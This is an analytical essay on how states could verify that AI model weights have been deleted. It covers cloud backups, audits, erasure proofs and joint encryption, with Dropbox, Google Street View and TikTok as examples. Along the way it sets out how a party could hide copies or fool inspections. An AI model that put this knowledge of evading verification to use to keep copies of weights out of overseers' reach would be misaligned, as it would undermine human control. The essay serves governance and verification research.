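Such software failed at Dropbox, an online file storage company. In January 2017, some users saw files reappear that they had deleted years earlier. Dropbox normally removed deleted files from its servers within 60 days, but Fortune (2017) reported that the company had kept some for as long as eight years. Ross_S, a Dropbox employee, explained on the company's forum that a bug had stopped the files from being fully deleted, and that the company had accidentally restored them to users' accounts while fixing the bug.

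The affected files had inconsistent metadata. In a statement quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Dropbox said it had "quarantined" them and excluded them from permanent deletion until it could correct the metadata. It said nobody had access to them during that time.

It is reasonable to set aside files that the software can't safely process, since a mistaken deletion could destroy someone else's data. But a report that counted only completed deletions would have omitted these files. Users learned of them because the repair went wrong. Otherwise, Dropbox would presumably have deleted the files, and their owners might never have known the company had kept them. An inspector could check for the same problem by asking a provider how many items its deletion software has set aside and how old the oldest is.

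### Failed restores

An inspector can also ask the developer to try to restore the weights. If the attempt succeeds, the model still exists. A failed attempt shows only that one person, with one set of permissions, couldn't restore the weights by one route on that day, and the developer chooses how hard to try.

It is harder for a developer to hide surviving backups if an inspector asks it to restore a file other than the weights. Suppose a developer deleted its weights and an unimportant spreadsheet from the same bucket on 1 March. If the inspector asks for the spreadsheet in June and an engineer restores it from a backup, that backup probably also contains the weights. The developer could defeat this test by refusing to restore anything, but claiming to have lost all its old backups would invite further questions.

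Even an honest failure leaves the provider's internal backups untested, because the customer has no command that reaches them.

### Bills and inventories

Cloud storage bills can help an outside party find copies that the developer has forgotten. A provider has a financial reason to charge for all the storage a customer uses, so the bill is a list of storage compiled by someone other than the engineers who made the copies. The outside party still has to trust that the provider's metering is accurate and that the developer has produced the bills for every account.

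One model is easy to miss in a large storage bill. A developer storing 50 petabytes at two cents per gigabyte per month would pay $1 million a month, and a forgotten one-terabyte model would account for 0.002% of that. The developer's bill also leaves out copies that somebody else pays for. A copy on the local drive of a rented machine may not appear separately, because the price of the machine usually includes the drive.

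An inventory is the developer's own list of where its copies are. An inspector can use it to decide where to look, but a mistake in it affects every check that depends on it. Google had such a problem with data from Street View, the service that photographs roads for its maps. Until May 2010, its cars also collected data from the Wi-Fi networks they passed. In November 2010, Google signed an undertaking with the British regulator, the ICO, to delete the data it had collected in Britain. According to the IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, Google said the following month that it had done so.

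On 27 July 2012, Google told the ICO that it still had a small part of the data. It had discovered this in an internal review, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and had also found data from at least ten other countries, including France, Ireland and Australia. In a statement reproduced in SCL's *Google's Street View and the ICO* (2012), the ICO said that keeping the data appeared to breach the undertaking. Google wanted to delete the remaining data immediately, but the ICO told it to keep the British data secure for investigators to examine, which delayed its deletion.

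In June 2013, the ICO ordered Google to delete the remaining data within 35 days and to report immediately "if any further disks are found". That wording suggests that Google had overlooked whole disks and that the ICO wasn't sure Google had now found them all. SCL's *Street View* (2013) quotes the ICO's head of enforcement as saying that failure to comply would be treated as contempt of court. Google's December 2010 statement had been wrong for 19 months, and Google discovered the error itself.

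### Why missed copies come in groups

A large number of copies makes some oversight likely even if the developer rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model has 200 copies, and the developer has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

On average, the developer would leave two of the 200 copies behind. To have a 95% chance of deleting them all, it would have to miss no more than about one copy in 3,900. In the invented example of a trillion-parameter model with 1,647 copies, a developer with a 1% error rate would have about a one in 15 million chance of deleting every copy.

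In practice, oversights aren't independent. If an account is missing from the inventory, the developer misses every copy in that account. The table compares three ways this could happen. In all three, each copy still has a 1% chance of being missed, and an average of two copies are still left behind.

| How the developer misses copies | Chance that none remains | Copies left if any remain |
|---|---|---|
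| Each copy separately | 13% | Usually one to four |
| By account, with ten accounts of 20 copies each | 90% | At least 20 |
| All together, with every copy in one account | 99% | 200 |

Grouping makes complete deletion more likely in this example, so the 13% figure isn't a prediction. But grouping also makes checking much less useful. If the developer missed copies independently, a second check that caught 99% of those left over would raise the chance of complete deletion from 13% to 98%. If the copies are grouped in ten accounts and the second check uses the same inventory as the first, it will miss any account the first one missed, and the chance will stay at 90% however many times the developer repeats the check.

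The developer also can't estimate the 1% from its own results. Even if it deleted 180 listed copies without error, that wouldn't show whether an account was missing from the list. An inspector therefore does better to draw up a second list from other sources, such as bills, network traffic records, equipment purchases and staff interviews, and compare it with the developer's.

### What security audits test

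Cloud providers often answer questions about deletion by offering an audit report. The usual American format is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines the procedures a company uses to manage risks, called controls. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year.

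One SOC 2 criterion covers making data on equipment unreadable before the company stops protecting that equipment. Another covers the disposal of confidential information, but it applies only if the company chooses to include confidentiality in the audit. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes controls for deleting information and for disposing of or reusing equipment.

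An auditor might read the provider's deletion policy, interview staff, check the retention settings on some backups and ask for the paperwork on a sample of retired drives. This can show that the provider has a working deletion process. Anyone relying on the audit has to trust the auditor, whom the provider pays, and the provider's account of which systems exist.

Sampling is a poor way to look for one surviving file. Suppose a provider fails to complete 1% of its deletions and an auditor checks 25 at random. The auditor has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of finding nothing wrong. With a failure rate of 20%, that chance would be less than 0.4%. Such an audit can catch a provider that routinely fails to delete data, but it can't show that a particular model is gone. For that, an outsider would have to commission an audit of that model's copies.

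### Inspecting disks and tapes

An inspector who doesn't trust records can examine the hardware. Reading a drive from end to end shows whether the areas that ordinary commands can reach contain a recognisable copy of the weights. The inspector still has to trust that these are the right drives, that nobody has swapped them, and that there are no others.

Google checks its own retired drives, and uses cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to stop people from taking equipment out of its data centres without permission. An outsider would have to rely on Google's own account of the results. A provider also has good reason not to let one customer's inspector read drives that contain other customers' data.

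Reading a full 40 TB tape takes more than a day, so an inspector with ten tape drives would need nearly four months to read 1,000 cartridges. Checking a random sample is quicker, but the weights could fit on a single cartridge, and an inspector who read 100 of the 1,000 would have a 10% chance of picking that one.

Encryption can make even a complete inspection inconclusive. Well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. A terabyte of random-looking bytes could be the encrypted weights, another customer's encrypted files, or random data written to erase the drive. The developer may say that it destroyed the key, but the inspector can't confirm that from the drive.

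### Proofs of secure erasure

An inspector can avoid this problem by choosing what goes on the device. In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector's computer, called the verifier, makes the device fill its memory with fresh random data and then prove that the data is there. If the new data fills the whole memory, none of the old data can remain in it.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) sets out the condition formally. Let V_mem be a value that the verifier holds and P_mem a value that the device, or "prover", holds. At some point during every successful run,

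V_mem = P_mem, and the size of V_mem equals the device's whole writable memory.

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the earliest protocol of this kind in 2010. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how it works. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device replies with a fingerprint of all of it, calculated with a secret key. The key is the last part of the random data, so the device can't calculate the fingerprint and discard the data as it arrives.

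Suppose the device has 1,000 bytes of memory and keeps ten bytes of its old contents. It then has room for only 990 of the random bytes and would have to guess the other ten to produce the right fingerprint. There are 2⁸⁰ possibilities, roughly a trillion trillion.

Sending that much data can be slow, so later protocols send a short random value and make the device calculate enough data from it to fill the memory. In a 2011 protocol, the device's work grows with the square of the memory size. A 2014 protocol is faster but is only proven to erase 1/32 of the memory.

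Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three small Texas Instruments microcontrollers, with a laptop connected over Bluetooth as the verifier. They found the protocols practical, though slow devices could take several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and network speed mattered more than earlier papers had suggested.

The largest device they tested had 440 KB of memory. A one-terabyte drive is about 2.3 million times as large, so it would take about five trillion times as much work if the work grew with the square of the size. Perito and Tsudik's method scales better. Sending a petabyte of random data to a storage cluster over a 100-gigabit connection would take about 22 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible.

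Cloud servers can already run a related procedure, a "proof of space", which shows that a machine has set aside a certain amount of storage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains why this procedure isn't suitable for proving erasure. To prove that it has stored m units of data, a machine needs memory that grows like m log m. With a billion units, log m is about 30, so leaving constant factors aside, the proof would cover about a thirtieth of the machine's memory, and old data could remain in the rest.

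Even a small share of storage left unverified can be enough to hold a model's weights. In one example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, a protocol guarantees the erasure of 90% of an 8 KB memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. On a server with 10 TB of storage, a 90% guarantee would leave 1 TB unaccounted for, enough for a whole model.

A dishonest operator could also get help from a second machine, which might store some of the random data or calculate the answers. Most protocols published before 2019 assume that the device is cut off from other machines during the test. Some newer ones time the replies instead. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the question must have come from within 150 metres. That would rule out a helper in another city, but in a data centre the helper could be in the next rack,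 and the verifier would have to measure differences of a few billionths of a second.

The inspector also has to know how much writable memory there is, which is difficult with flash drives because of their spare areas. Gil-Pons and colleagues say these protocols are designed to remove malicious software from cheap devices, not to defeat advanced forensic methods.

The most important limitation is that the proof covers only one device. If the developer had copied the weights from a server to another country an hour before the test, the server would still pass without any cheating on the test itself. Garg and colleagues mention limited storage as one of the special cases in which certifying deletion may be possible, but the limit would have to apply to all the storage the developer could use. Another special case is data held in quantum form, but this doesn't help with weights that already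 exist as ordinary files.

These proofs could still be useful when a developer closes a training cluster and the inspector has a reliable list of its machines. The inspector would need to test all the machines at the same time, because otherwise the operator could move the weights to one that had already passed.

### TikTok's promise to delete American data

TikTok and the US government negotiated an unusually detailed plan for outsiders to confirm a deletion. The government feared that China could obtain data about Americans through ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese-founded parent company. TikTok proposed to keep the data with Oracle, an American cloud provider, and to delete the copies on its other servers.

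Under a draft agreement of 23 August 2022, included in papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), ByteDance would have 120 days after transferring the data to destroy every remaining copy, "wherever located", and would report its progress each month. Within another 60 days, an auditor would check the American systems. The government could object to the choice of auditor and to the method. The auditor could enter buildings, interview staff and inspect hardware, records and correspondence. ByteDance would have 30 days to correct any problem, if necessary by shutting down systems that still held the data.

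The checks outside the United States were weaker. ByteDance would certify that it had destroyed the data worldwide, using a process it had developed with a government-approved third party. The third party would have similar access and could demand corrections. After that, ByteDance would certify once a year that it had no copies, but the draft didn't require a new inspection. The draft also required only NIST's "Clear" level of erasure, which doesn't protect against recovery in a laboratory. If a court had ordered ByteDance to preserve some of the data, an approved outsider could hold it until the order ended.

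The two sides never concluded the agreement, but TikTok voluntarily began part of the work. The dates below come mainly from TikTok's fact sheet *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | TikTok sends all new US user data to Oracle but still backs it up to its own servers in Virginia and Singapore |
| October 2022 | TikTok stops making these backups |
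| March 2023 | TikTok begins deleting old US data from servers outside Oracle |
| January 2024 | TikTok describes the deletion of backup data as "currently underway" |

TikTok said in 2022 that it would eventually delete the copies in Singapore, according to TechRadar's *TikTok moves US user data to Oracle servers amid fresh privacy concerns*. In his *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2023), TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said he expected the company to finish later that year. He also told the committee that TikTok had hired an outside auditor to help with the deletion, Defense One (2023) reported. TikTok still hadn't finished by January 2024, about ten months after it began deleting them.

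The government decided that TikTok's proposals as a whole were not enough, and Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business. A federal appeals court upheld the law on 6 December 2024. In its opinion, reproduced in the appendix to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the court accepted that the draft agreement would have reduced the risk to some extent. But the government doubted that it had the "visibility and resources" to monitor whether TikTok kept its promises, and it didn't trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. The judges deferred to the government on both points.

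These objections concerned the whole agreement, including TikTok's software and recommendations, but they apply strongly to deletion. Although the auditor could have inspected any system it knew about, the government would still have had to trust ByteDance not to hide others.

In a later outside review, the security company HaystackID (2025) said it had found no sharing of protected US user data with China "at this point in testing". It listed tests, begun in July 2024, of TikTok's apps, network gateways and source code, but no search for old copies. Tests of where data flows now can't show whether a backup from 2021 is still on a server in Singapore.

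By TikTok's own account, in Chew's testimony and the company's fact sheet, the deletion had started but was unfinished in January 2024. Neither these sources nor HaystackID's announcement includes an auditor's finding that the old copies were gone. The American-controlled joint venture now responsible for securing US users' data promises third-party certifications, according to Silver Lake, one of its investors. But certifying the systems that hold the data today wouldn't reveal what happened to the backups in Virginia and Singapore.

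## What residual copies mean for an agreement to delete models

If two rival states agreed to destroy certain AI models, each would worry that the other was hiding a copy, as the US government worried about ByteDance. Storage systems also keep extra copies, so even two honest states would need months to finish, and inspectors could later find copies that nobody meant to keep.

Arms control offers only partial precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap. Unlike model weights, those warships couldn't be backed up. An agreement between two states to delete AI models might cover weights that companies in both states store in commercial clouds and have never published.

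### The order of the work

The states first have to agree on which files to delete: the finished weights, the checkpoints, and any merged, compressed or distilled versions that the agreement covers. Inspectors also need to record each file's hash, so that they can recognise an exact copy later without keeping the weights. They have to do this before the developer destroys the encryption keys, because afterwards nobody can tell an encrypted model from random data.

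Checks on how a developer trained its model also have to come before deletion. One method is to re-run part of the training and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that this requires someone to store the training data. A developer that deletes everything before these checks are done may destroy evidence that the rival state wants to see.

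The storage systems largely dictate the order of the remaining steps.

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new copies | Otherwise engineers add copies while inspectors are still listing the old ones |
| 2. List every account and region | Replication rules and backup schedules show where copies went, so someone must record them before removing them |
| 3. Stop replication and backup jobs | A backup made the night before the deletion can last for months |
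| 4. Release locks and turn off soft deletion | Delete commands fail on locked versions, and Google applies a new soft deletion setting only to later deletions |
| 5. Delete every version | A plain delete may only hide the file, and deleting it from one bucket may leave its replicas intact |
| 6. Wait for expiry | The provider's own backups expire on the provider's schedule |
| 7. Check | An earlier inspection would find many copies that are still waiting to expire |

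To freeze the models, each developer blocks every account from reading the weights, except the few that inspectors need. A copy made after the freeze is much harder to explain as an oversight.

Developers should exclude only the weights from their backups, since stopping all backups for weeks would put unrelated data at risk. They can't exclude the weights from the cloud provider's internal backups, so the provider has to take part. On Amazon's S3, they also have to clear any unfinished replication, because expiry rules skip a version that is waiting to be copied.

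To remove model weights held under an S3 compliance lock, a developer has to destroy the encryption key, wait for the lock to expire, or close the account after deleting everything else in it. Court orders are another obstacle. If a judge had ordered a company to preserve a model, the company's government would need either the legal power to override the order or the other state's consent to delay the deletion.

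The wait lasts until the last known copy is due to expire. If the states want to inspect sooner, they can exchange lists of the copies they expect to remain, with the date each should disappear.

### Who could reverse the deletion

If both states delete their models on 1 February 2027 and their providers have up to 180 days to finish, as under Google's contract, the deletion may not be final until 31 July. Until then, a provider's staff might be able to restore a model from an internal backup, and the state that promised to delete it might have the legal power to order them to.

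A thief or a disloyal employee with access to the backups could also recover the model, and engineers could bring it back by accident when restoring other data.

The two states may not lose their models at the same time. If one state's provider took 30 days to erase every copy and the other's took 180, the first state would have no model from 3 March, while its rival could still recover one until 31 July. A government that expected to spend five months at this disadvantage might refuse to sign.

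Cryptographic erasure could let both sides finish deleting their models on the same day. Each side would keep one encrypted copy until both had cleared everything else, and then both would destroy their keys. Either side could still cheat by copying its key beforehand.

A state may be more willing to start deleting if the deletion is reversible, because it could recover its model if the other side broke the agreement in the first few weeks. But reversibility also makes a crisis more dangerous, because each government has a reason to restore its own model first if it suspects that its rival is about to do so.

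### When inspectors find a copy

Suppose the waiting period has ended, both sides have certified that they are finished, and inspectors find a complete set of weights in an old snapshot. The state responsible says that an automatic schedule made the snapshot and everyone forgot about it. That may well be true, as it apparently was when Google found more Street View data, but a state hiding the weights would give the same explanation.

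How suspicious the find is depends on how often honest parties leave copies behind. Let p be the chance, before the inspection, that a party is hiding weights. Let d be the chance that inspectors find a copy if it is, and e the chance that they find one if it is honest. After a find, the chance that the party is hiding weights is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)e)

Suppose p is 10% and d is 50%. Out of 1,000 inspected parties, 100 would be hiding weights, and inspectors would find copies at 50 of them. If honest parties leave findable copies 40% of the time, inspectors would also find copies at 360 of the 900 honest parties. Of the 410 parties with finds, 50, or about 12%, would be hiding weights. If honest parties leave findable copies only 2% of the time, inspectors would find copies at 18 of them, and about 74% of the parties with finds would be hiding weights.

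| Honest parties with findable copies | Finds per 1,000 inspections | Chance of hiding after a find | Chance of hiding after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 410 | 12% | 8% |
| 10% | 140 | 36% | 6% |
| 2% | 68 | 74% | 5% |

These rates are invented, but they show why both sides should clean up thoroughly before inspections begin. When honest parties are careless, finding a leftover copy barely raises the suspicion of cheating above the original 10%, so a cheat can more easily pass off a hidden copy as a mistake. Careful deletion by an honest state makes that excuse less believable for its rival and protects the honest state from false accusations. Each state therefore has an interest in how well the other's companies manage their storage.

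After the wait, an amnesty of a month or two would help, because each side could search again and report any leftover copies without penalty. A cheat would gain little, since reporting a copy means giving it up. The amnesty should end before inspectors name the sites they want to visit, so that nobody can report a copy only because inspectors are about to find it.

Signs of recent use can also help inspectors tell hidden copies from forgotten ones. Suppose every hidden copy shows such signs, such as a read after the freeze, but only one in 20 forgotten copies does. Even if honest parties leave copies 40% of the time, inspectors would find only 18 recently used copies at honest parties, against 50 at cheats. Finding a recently used copy would therefore raise the probability that the party is cheating to 74%, so the access logs may be better evidence than the file itself.

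The 50% estimate of the chance of catching a cheat may be too high. Baker and colleagues assume that a party trying to hide a violation will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. For weights, that is probably a drive in a safe rather than a cloud storage bucket that shows up on the company's monthly bill. If inspectors would find a deliberately hidden copy only 5% of the time, and honest parties leave copies 2% of the time, finding a copy raises the probability of cheating to only 22%. Most of the copies that inspectors found would then be innocent, and inspectors would miss most of the deliberately hidden ones.

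Inspectors who find a residual copy should therefore ask questions before the party is punished. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence in general. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the particular site or staff, and then demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they could require the party to switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. Partial penalties would deter a party from committing many small violations that each look like an accident.

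In a dispute, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days may be too short to find out who set up a snapshot schedule years earlier. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against dangerous AI development, and a 12% suspicion would be a poor basis for any of these.

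The draft also allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but they suit chips better than files. The state has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. That could stop someone from driving away with a rack of chips. But a site with a fast connection could send a terabyte of weights elsewhere and overwrite its own copy in much less than 24 hours. The agreement's Executive Council must also approve these inspections unanimously. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites.

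### Why the main studies focus on chips

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly start with the chips that train and run models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. They also prefer rules about which models developers may create over rules about how people use them. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, while stored data takes up very little.

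Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, base their draft on the same idea. It requires states to put nearly all their AI chips in monitored facilities, where people could still use them to run older models. No article requires anyone to delete stored weights. The draft is much stricter about hardware, and even a broken chip counts as working until officials have certified its destruction.

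Part of the reason is that deletion would come too late for many models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. They would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

Monitoring AI chips doesn't reveal stored weights, because a drive in a cupboard uses no electricity, gives off no heat and needs no AI chips. But anyone who wants to offer a large model to millions of people needs many chips, so controlling the chips limits what people can do with a hidden copy.

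The draft's chip monitoring doesn't prevent all use of leftover copies, because it exempts groups of chips whose combined speed is no more than that of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. The draft mentions eight H100s as a possible lower limit, but their 640 GB could still hold a trillion-parameter model compressed to 560 GB.

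A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations to produce one token (a word or part of one) if it uses every weight. At full theoretical speed, sixteen chips could produce about 8,000 tokens a second, though real systems are slower. This is far too little for a popular chatbot but could be plenty for a small team of hackers.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. Their study covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at that scale to be dangerous. They use "halt" to mean no further development or large-scale deployment of a risky model, so a halted model could stay in storage.

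Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree that controls on training aren't enough once someone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Their draft allowed older models partly because, in August 2025, existing ones didn't obviously seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, as GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability shows, so stored weights are now a bigger concern.

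### Four ways to handle the weights

No arrangement would remove all doubt, so the states have to decide which risks they can accept. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who said in 1988, about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

The states could delete the models and wait for the backups to expire. This needs no new technology and could begin at once. It works best if both states use providers with firm deadlines for deleting backups and have no long-term locks that prevent deletion. During the wait, they could reduce the risk by monitoring the provider's backup systems and the large clusters that could run a restored model. The main weakness is that a state can hide a copy before the process begins, and that copy would not expire.

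**Keeping weights in a few declared stores would help inspectors.** If developers followed RAND's advice to keep weights on few systems, a copy anywhere else would be suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre and having inspectors watch that data centre closely. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that study says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if a small number of data centres can protect the weights from theft.

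Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how fast data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can't join a large training run. The limit would still allow for the text that users send and receive, but it would slow down anyone trying to copy the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte would take more than 11 days.

This approach has to start before training does, because declaring a store today does not account for copies made last year. Governments may also fear that a list of stores would show an enemy what to target. Baker and colleagues discuss this risk for data centres and note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors could also create more copies. Under MIRI's draft, the international body that monitors medium-sized training runs can ask for checkpoints, including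 the finished model, so its own storage would have to be on the list.

**Seal the weights under joint custody.** State B could encrypt its model m with its own key, and State A could then encrypt the result with another:

c = E_A(E_B(m))

Nobody could open the sealed file without both keys, and either state could make it permanently unreadable by destroying its own key. This would suit a developer that has promised to preserve its models, or a court that wants to keep evidence. The states could also reopen the model together if they later found a safe use for it.

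Harack and colleagues describe double encryption by two states as a way to install an approved model in a weapon so that nobody can copy it elsewhere. They call the hardware design highly speculative. States that only wanted to store the model wouldn't need to run it, but State A would still have to know that State B had sealed the real weights and not a file of random numbers. The two states could check the file's hash in a data centre that both had inspected, which Harack and colleagues propose for other kinds of verification. Even then, State B could have kept an unsealed copy.

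**An agreement could control the chips and leave the files alone.** Then no one would have to search for small, easily copied files, and people could go on using older models. A forgotten snapshot would also be much less alarming than under Miotti's proposed ban, because possessing the weights would break no rule. But people could still run a dangerous model on small groups of unmonitored chips, and a state that seized back its monitored chips could use stored weights within hours.

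Encryption could narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might encrypt every copy of a model so that only chips with built-in monitoring could decrypt it. A forgotten backup would then be useless on a machine without such chips. However, they say that such security features still face unsolved technical problems, and existing chips may need replacing. Encryption would also not cover any unencrypted copy made earlier.

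Chip control and deletion work best together, because a state with enough free chips can train a deleted model again. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s could carry out 10^24 operations in less than three hours. A model that took 10^27 operations would take the same chips nearly four months. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, the four months of training would fall to about two weeks. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

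Deletion matters most if the agreement breaks down. MIRI's draft requires a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its monitored chips, but not to delete its weights. A state that had kept a frontier model on a drive could run it as soon as it obtained enough new chips, while one that had deleted every copy would need far more chips, and time to train the model again.
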